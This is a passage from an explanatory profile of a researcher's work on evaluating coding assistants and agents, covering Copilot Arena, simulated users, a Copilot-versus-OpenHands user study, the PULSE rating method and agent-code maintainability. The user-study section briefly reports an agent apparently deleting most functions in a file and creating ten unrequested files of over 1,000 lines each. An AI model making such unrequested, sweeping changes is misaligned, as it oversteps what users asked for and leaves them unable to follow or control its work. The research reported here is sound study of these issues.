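Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, so a suggestion has to fit both what comes before the cursor and what comes after. Some coding models learn this in training, but most chat models learn only to write from beginning to end. When the team asked chat models for just the missing piece, the models often repeated the surrounding code or got the format wrong.

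The solution was to let the models write a more natural stretch of code and trim it afterwards. The prompt tells the model to repeat some of the code before the gap, fill the gap, and then repeat some of the code after it. Suppose the file has "total = price *" before the cursor and "print(total)" on the next line. The model writes "total = price * quantity" and then "print(total)". The extension removes from this output the code that is already in the file, which leaves "quantity".

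On a benchmark of 1,640 such gaps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 56 to 73 percent with one common prompt format, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 7 to 49 percent. The method helped in over 90 percent of the combinations of model and prompt format that the team tried.

#### From votes to a ranking

To turn votes into a ranking, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

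P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The fitting procedure finds the scores that best predict the recorded votes. Of the ten models, DeepSeek's coding model scored highest, at 0.07, and GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at −0.15. The formula gives e^0.07 / (e^0.07 + e^−0.15) = 1.073 / (1.073 + 0.861), or about 0.55, so DeepSeek's model should beat GPT-4o mini only about 55 percent of the time.

The real difference in quality is probably larger than that, because users chose the top suggestion 86 percent of the time. The order is random, so this habit doesn't favour any model, but it pulls every model's win rate towards 50 percent. The team argues that users weren't choosing automatically, because they took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one.

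Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close behind DeepSeek, followed by Mistral's Codestral. These models are all from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but its disagreement with other rankings is still of interest. Chi and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three static benchmarks. Smaller models, such as Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B, tended to do better on the benchmarks than with users.

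The team attributes this to differences between people's actual work and the benchmarks. The users' files covered 103 programming languages, and only 18 percent of the work was algorithm design, which many benchmarks focus on. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities* (2025), Chen said that people "might keep everything in one big file", and that models like DeepSeek handled this better than smaller ones like Qwen. When the team compared web and server code with algorithmic problems, 28 of 90 win rates changed substantially, but only six did when it compared Python with other languages.

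This explanation is plausible, but the correlations are rough. They cover at most ten models, five of which have nearly the same score, so a few more votes could reorder the middle of the table. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A vote is also weak evidence that the code is correct. The median user voted seven seconds after seeing the suggestions, usually too soon to have tested anything. If a programmer picks a neat suggestion with a hidden bug, it counts as a win even if they delete it a minute later. Longer suggestions won more often, though the ranking barely changed when the team adjusted for length and delay. There is also no vote when both suggestions are bad, and users could not declare a tie, according to LMArena's *Copilot Arena* (2024), the team's blog post on its first results.

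RealHumanEval had already found that people may accept few suggestions from a model that saves them time. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that preference shouldn't be the only measure of a model, and propose tracking how long accepted code survives. But voters can give credit for a slightly wrong suggestion that is still useful, which an automatic test would fail.

### *When Benchmarks Talk*

During her PhD, Chen was also a visiting researcher with He He at New York University. The two were co-senior authors of *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025), which studied interaction more cheaply by replacing the programmer with a language model. The paper used this simulated user to turn three static benchmarks into conversations and test ten models.

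One problem is to calculate how long a passenger in a given seat will wait for lunch while two flight attendants serve the plane. The full version gives the order in which they serve the rows and seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortens each problem to one sentence that leaves out such details, and the tested model writes a program from that sentence. The simulated user, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is given the full problem and a correct solution and comments on the attempt, for example by pointing out that the seat order is wrong. The tested model then revises its program, and the exchange lasts up to five rounds.

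The simulated user gave four kinds of feedback: a paragraph, a sentence, specific changes to the code, and a rewritten version of the short problem. The table shows the average percentage of test cases passed. In the "self-critique" row, models started from the short problem and revised their own work without a user.

| Setting | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
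| Short problem, self-critique | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| With paragraph feedback | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| With sentence feedback | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| With code feedback | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| With a rewritten problem | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

Feedback often made up for most of the missing detail, and on two benchmarks models given code feedback scored higher than they did with the full problem. The comparison favored the models with feedback, which had up to five attempts and help from a user who knew the answer.

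The rankings also shifted, with some models moving four places on LiveCodeBench. On Pan and colleagues' own measure, where 0 means identical rankings and 0.73 means unrelated ones, the original ranking and the one with code feedback were 0.22 to 0.35 apart. That suggests a milder change than their conclusion that relative performance changes "radically". The strongest models mostly stayed near the top, while the weaker ones moved around more.

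It is unclear whether real programmers would produce the same shifts. Chen had reason for caution, because she had already tested language models as substitutes for people in a study of opinion surveys, with Lindia Tjuatja as co-first author. Small changes in the wording of a survey question are known to affect people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with a statement, so "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united?" draws more agreement than a neutral choice between "more united" and "more divided".

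*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differed either in one of five ways known to shift people's answers or only by typos or scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. No model reproduced all five human patterns, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some of the errors. Models further trained on human feedback reacted less to the biased wording and more to the errors. A model whose answers matched the overall spread of public opinion didn't necessarily react to wording as people do.

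Those models dated from 2023 or earlier, and answering a survey differs from reviewing code. But the result suggests that a simulated user can sound right on average and still react to the wrong things. Pan and colleagues say their simulated user should not stand in for real users. They checked that its feedback was usually right about whether the code worked, but they did not compare it with feedback from people. Mozannar and colleagues had proposed a stricter test: a simulated programmer should reproduce the trends from RealHumanEval's human participants before anyone uses it as a benchmark.

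## Coding agents and her position in 2026

Copilot Arena and RealHumanEval tested coding assistants. In 2025 Chen turned to coding agents, which do more of the work by themselves. She did much of this research with Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, a co-author of her survey-wording study, at OpenHands (formerly All Hands AI), which develops a leading open-source coding agent of the same name. Neubig founded the company with Robert Brennan and Xingyao Wang and is its chief scientist, according to the profile published with Brennan's *Sandboxes Aren't Optional*.

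### Copilot against an agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues compared the coding agent OpenHands with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with autocomplete and chat. Chen was first author, and the paper appeared at CHI in 2026. All 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent before.

Each participant spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task. Some collected and analysed data from the web, some added a feature to an existing project, and some fixed a bug in one. The team took the tasks from two agent benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench, choosing ones that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

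Participants got five of 20 tasks right with Copilot and 12 of 20 with OpenHands (p = 0.02). Those who succeeded took an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 27.9 with OpenHands, but they spent only 12.5 of the OpenHands minutes reading the agent's work or writing the next message. The agent was working for the rest of the time, and one participant wrote, "im just kind of sitting there". So OpenHands needed less of the user's attention, but it would save time only for someone who had something else to do while it worked.

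Much of the effort OpenHands saved was in getting the code to run. With Copilot, people had to install the right version of Python and the right packages themselves, which took one participant about eight minutes. OpenHands usually did this without being told.

The difference in correct answers is large for such a small study. The time comparison is less reliable because it covers only successful attempts. Nobody solved a data analysis task with Copilot, so those tasks count only towards the other tool's average. Three of the four authors, including Chen, also listed the company behind OpenHands as an affiliation.

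Participants said that OpenHands let them do things they couldn't do before and took less mental effort. They had no clear preference between OpenHands and Copilot on speed, concentration or overall satisfaction. Still, many would have preferred to keep using Copilot, and 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better.

Participants' messages and comments show what they found hard to follow. One asked OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another "did not expect 10 files to be created with more than 1000 lines each". A third said that working through the errors in Copilot's code made the changes easier to understand.

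Chen and colleagues concluded that agents should make their actions understandable, avoid doing more than the user wants, and use the person's effort well. The first recommendation returns to the subject of Chen's early work, explanations. Most research on how people use explanations concerns a model's predictions, but an agent's user needs to know, for example, why it changed six files. The team did not test explanations of an agent's actions, and the Feedzai results are a reason not to assume that they would help.

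### PULSE

A study with 20 people is too small to compare many versions of an agent. Copilot Arena had solved this problem by counting each accepted suggestion as a vote, but there is no such signal for agents. A user who sends another message may be building on the agent's work or asking it to fix a mistake.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, therefore asked users for ratings and used a model to estimate the missing ones. Chen was again first author, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2026. Their method, PULSE, has three steps:

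1. Collect ratings. Each time OpenHands stops working, the chat window invites the user to give it one to five stars. The team gathered 1,747 rated sessions, with an average of 4.07 stars. Only about 5 percent of sessions got a rating.
2. Train a predictor. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns to predict the rating from 15 features of the session. The most informative were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code, meaning that it sent its changes to the project's shared repository.
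3. Combine the two. The predictor estimates ratings for all sessions, and the difference between its estimates for rated and unrated sessions corrects the average of the real ratings.

The third step uses a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. For each version of the agent,

estimated satisfaction = R + λ × (U − P)

R is the average real rating, P is the average predicted rating for the same sessions, and U is the average predicted rating for the unrated sessions. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. The method calculates λ from the data, and it is close to zero if the predictions are only weakly correlated with the real ratings.

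In an invented example, version A has 150 rated sessions averaging 4.0 stars. The predicted average is 3.9 for those sessions and 4.1 for the 3,000 unrated ones, which suggests that the rated sessions happened to be slightly worse than usual. If λ is 0.5, the estimate rises to 4.0 + 0.5 × (4.1 − 3.9) = 4.1. Version B's actual ratings average 3.9, and its predicted averages are 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.9 for unrated ones, so its estimate falls to 3.85. The gap between the versions widens from 0.1 to 0.25 stars.

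The team used PULSE to study the agent's language model, planning and memory. The tests covered about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. The team ran each test for two to three weeks and randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent.

| Change to OpenHands | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +5.9% |
| GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.8% |
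| Showing the user a task list for complex jobs | +3.1% |
| Summarising old steps after 80 steps instead of 120 | No significant effect |

The last result was also useful, because the shorter memory saves about half a cent per step. The models are from 2025, so the first two rows are now out of date.

#### How precise are the results?

On average, PULSE's confidence intervals were 39.5 percent narrower than those from the real ratings alone. For the comparison of the two Claude models, the interval was −4.0 to 11.8 percent with the real ratings alone and 2.0 to 8.1 percent with PULSE. That comparison and the one on planning were statistically significant only with PULSE.

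This improvement is hard to reconcile with the predictor's accuracy. Its correlation with real ratings was just 0.29, though that was higher than for the language models the team tried as judges. With plenty of unrated sessions, the narrowest interval this technique can give is about √(1 − r²) times the ordinary width, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.29 would therefore narrow the interval by at most about 4 percent, and a 40 percent reduction would take a correlation of about 0.8. A predictor can look that accurate on sessions it was trained on, but the intervals would then be too narrow. Until there is a better explanation, the two results that depend on PULSE are less certain than they look.

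The technique also assumes that the rated sessions are a random sample, but these users chose whether to rate. If annoyed users tend to leave without rating, PULSE can correct for this only to the extent that the predictor can detect their annoyance. The remaining error cancels out if it is the same for both versions, but it may differ. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32 percent fewer user messages, which the team takes as a sign that people gave up early.

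#### Ratings and benchmarks

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. Benchmark results and user ratings differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9 percent lower. Chen and colleagues report a correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences of −0.11 in their text and −0.18 in their table. In the comparison between the two Claude models, it was 0.66. With only seven data points, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero. The differences on individual task types, such as writing new programs, are more informative, though some types had as few as 35 ratings.

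A star rating also doesn't record whether the code works, or whether an unhappy user disliked the code, the wait or the agent's manner. Users who rate a session as it ends can't yet know how hard the code will be to change later. The team suggests adding a measure of whether the agent resolved the issue. Chen's earlier studies support this quite strongly, because people in them often liked the help that made them do worse.

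### Judging agents by how they use effort

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025), by Shannon Zejiang Shen of MIT, Chen and colleagues, criticises the usual goal of agent design. Shen and Chen were co-first authors. Shen presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop as *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, and it appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

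Shen, Chen and their co-authors argue that a person's first request to an agent rarely covers everything they need. They therefore object to the usual aim of developers, which is to make an agent turn one request into a finished product with as little human involvement as possible. Sometimes people don't know what they want until they have seen some results. In one of the paper's examples, a data scientist asks for an analysis of a coffee survey and gets a complete report with hundreds of lines of code. The report contains wrong assumptions, but it is too long to check, and the data scientist doesn't know what to ask next. In other cases the request isn't the real goal, as when a student asks for homework answers but also needs to pass the exam.

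They conclude that an agent should be judged by what the person and the agent achieve together for a given amount of the person's effort. More effort should bring better results, and the agent should keep the person involved for as long as that is worthwhile. They turn this into three measures:

- Overall utility is the best quality reached at any point.
- Refinement gain is the best quality minus the quality of the first draft.
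- Usability drop is the quality lost if the user quits after a set number of rounds without progress.

To try these out, they had agents plan trips with a simulated user. GPT-4o played the traveller, whose preferences the agent had to find out. The agent worked alone, with the user, or with the user and an extra step in which it decided whether to consult them. The table shows the average score of the final plan, out of 1.

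| Model | Alone | With user | With user and extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.441 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.496 | 0.498 |

Working with a user who knew the answers helped the agents surprisingly little. Plans stopped improving after about five rounds, and GPT-4o did worse with the user than alone, partly because it got stuck repeating actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse or somewhat better depending on the extra step. For Claude Sonnet 4, the extra step barely changed the final plan but made the agent slower to reach it. An impatient user would have lost 35 percent of the final quality with the extra step and 21 percent without it.

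These results come from older models on a single task, and the simulated user is open to the same doubts as the one in *When Benchmarks Talk*. The measure of effort is also crude, because it counts only rounds, and typing "yes" counts as much as reading a long itinerary. Refinement gain can mislead too, because an agent that produces a perfect first draft scores zero on it.

The argument depends on whether better models will make human involvement unnecessary, not on this experiment. Shen and colleagues accept that full automation suits some tasks, but they expect collaboration to remain necessary because people find it hard to state all their requirements in advance. That seems right for the coffee survey, where the data scientist learns what to ask by looking at the data. It is less convincing for the trip to Rome, another of their examples, if a better agent could ask a few good questions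 at the start.

### Building on agents' code

Chen was last author of a June 2026 paper from He He's group at New York University. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether code written by an agent causes trouble for the next agent that has to change it. Their framework, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark problem into two tasks:

1. The team deletes the bodies of the functions that the problem involves. An agent rewrites them from a description, and the team keeps its version only if the project's existing tests pass and the original problem is still unsolved.
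2. An agent then tries to solve the original problem, starting either from the rewritten code (agent-then-agent) or from the developers' own code (human-then-agent).

The second task and its tests are the same in both conditions, so any difference in success should come from who wrote the earlier code. The team drew 1,377 problems from four benchmarks. The table shows the change in agents' success rate, in percentage points, when they built on agent-written code.

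| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 cases. The exceptions were GPT-5 on two benchmarks, Claude on FeatBench, and MiniMax on FeatBench, where there was no difference.

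Many of these numbers rest on very few problems. The table covers only the 406 problems that passed the filter for all four models. Only 16 of them are from FeatBench, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there amounts to one problem, as does each difference in the Multilingual row. The team also ran each condition only once, and an agent that solves a problem on one attempt may fail on the next. There is much stronger evidence for the overall direction. In the full data, an agent succeeded in one condition and failed in the other in 454 cases, and 64 percent of these favoured the human-written code.

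Standard measures of code quality, such as length and the number of branches, mostly did not predict when only the human-written version would lead to success. A better predictor was whether the first agent had changed how the code handles bad input or errors. For example, a developer's function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value and reports no error. Such changes multiplied the odds that only the human-written version would lead to success by 1.8. But a language model that reviewed the failures traced only about a fifth of them to a change of this kind, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

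Some of it may have little to do with maintainability. The benchmark tests were written for the developers' code. If a test expects a particular error that wasn't in the description, the agent's version can fail even though it is no harder to work with. The team also didn't have people do the second task, so the results don't show whether human programmers find agents' code harder to maintain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 date from 2025, and much stronger models had replaced them by December 2026.

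An independent study from October 2026, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used newer models. Its lead author is Ruwei Pan of Peking University, not the Jane Pan who worked with Chen. Pan, Zhang and colleagues built 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own.

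The agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower on their own code than on the developers', close to CodeThread's average gap of about 5.5 points across the four models. The gap grew to 14 points if all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. But the Peking-led team found a different cause. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code was already failing tests from an earlier task, and the next agent almost never repaired it. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', though that difference could be due to chance.

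The two studies do disagree, because CodeThread found a gap even though it used only agent code that had passed the existing tests. Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. CodeThread made the agent rewrite the same functions that the next task concerned. In the October study, over a quarter of the later tasks had no functional connection with the earlier ones, and the changes were small, typically 17 lines. The October results are also consistent with a modest disadvantage, which would bring them closer to CodeThread's. On the new task alone, the interval for code that passed its tests runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better.

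Pan and colleagues advise checking that all earlier tests still pass before accepting an agent's change, and that advice is sound on either account. CodeThread adds a reason to write tests for bad input too, since tests without bad input can miss a change in how code handles errors.

### Her public position

In her talks, Chen presents software as a test case for AI at work more generally. One slide of her autumn 2025 talk at Carnegie Mellon, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Coding Agents*, reads "Increased autonomy, increased risk", and on the next she says the concerns go beyond software engineering. To address them, she starts with evaluation that includes people, and she ends the talk with the three aims from the Copilot study. In that study, she and her co-authors wrote that coding agents would need close human supervision until they proved highly reliable in many settings.

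In the abstract of her January 2026 talk at the University of Waterloo, Chen argues that current AI systems "are not explicitly designed for collaboration" although people increasingly work alongside them. She proposes building AI co-workers that collaborate "productively and reliably" with people, and suggests proactive agents as one way to do this.

According to Chen's homepage on 11 June 2026, she was finishing her PhD and spending time at OpenHands. The CodeThread paper, from the same month, lists her affiliation as Carnegie Mellon.
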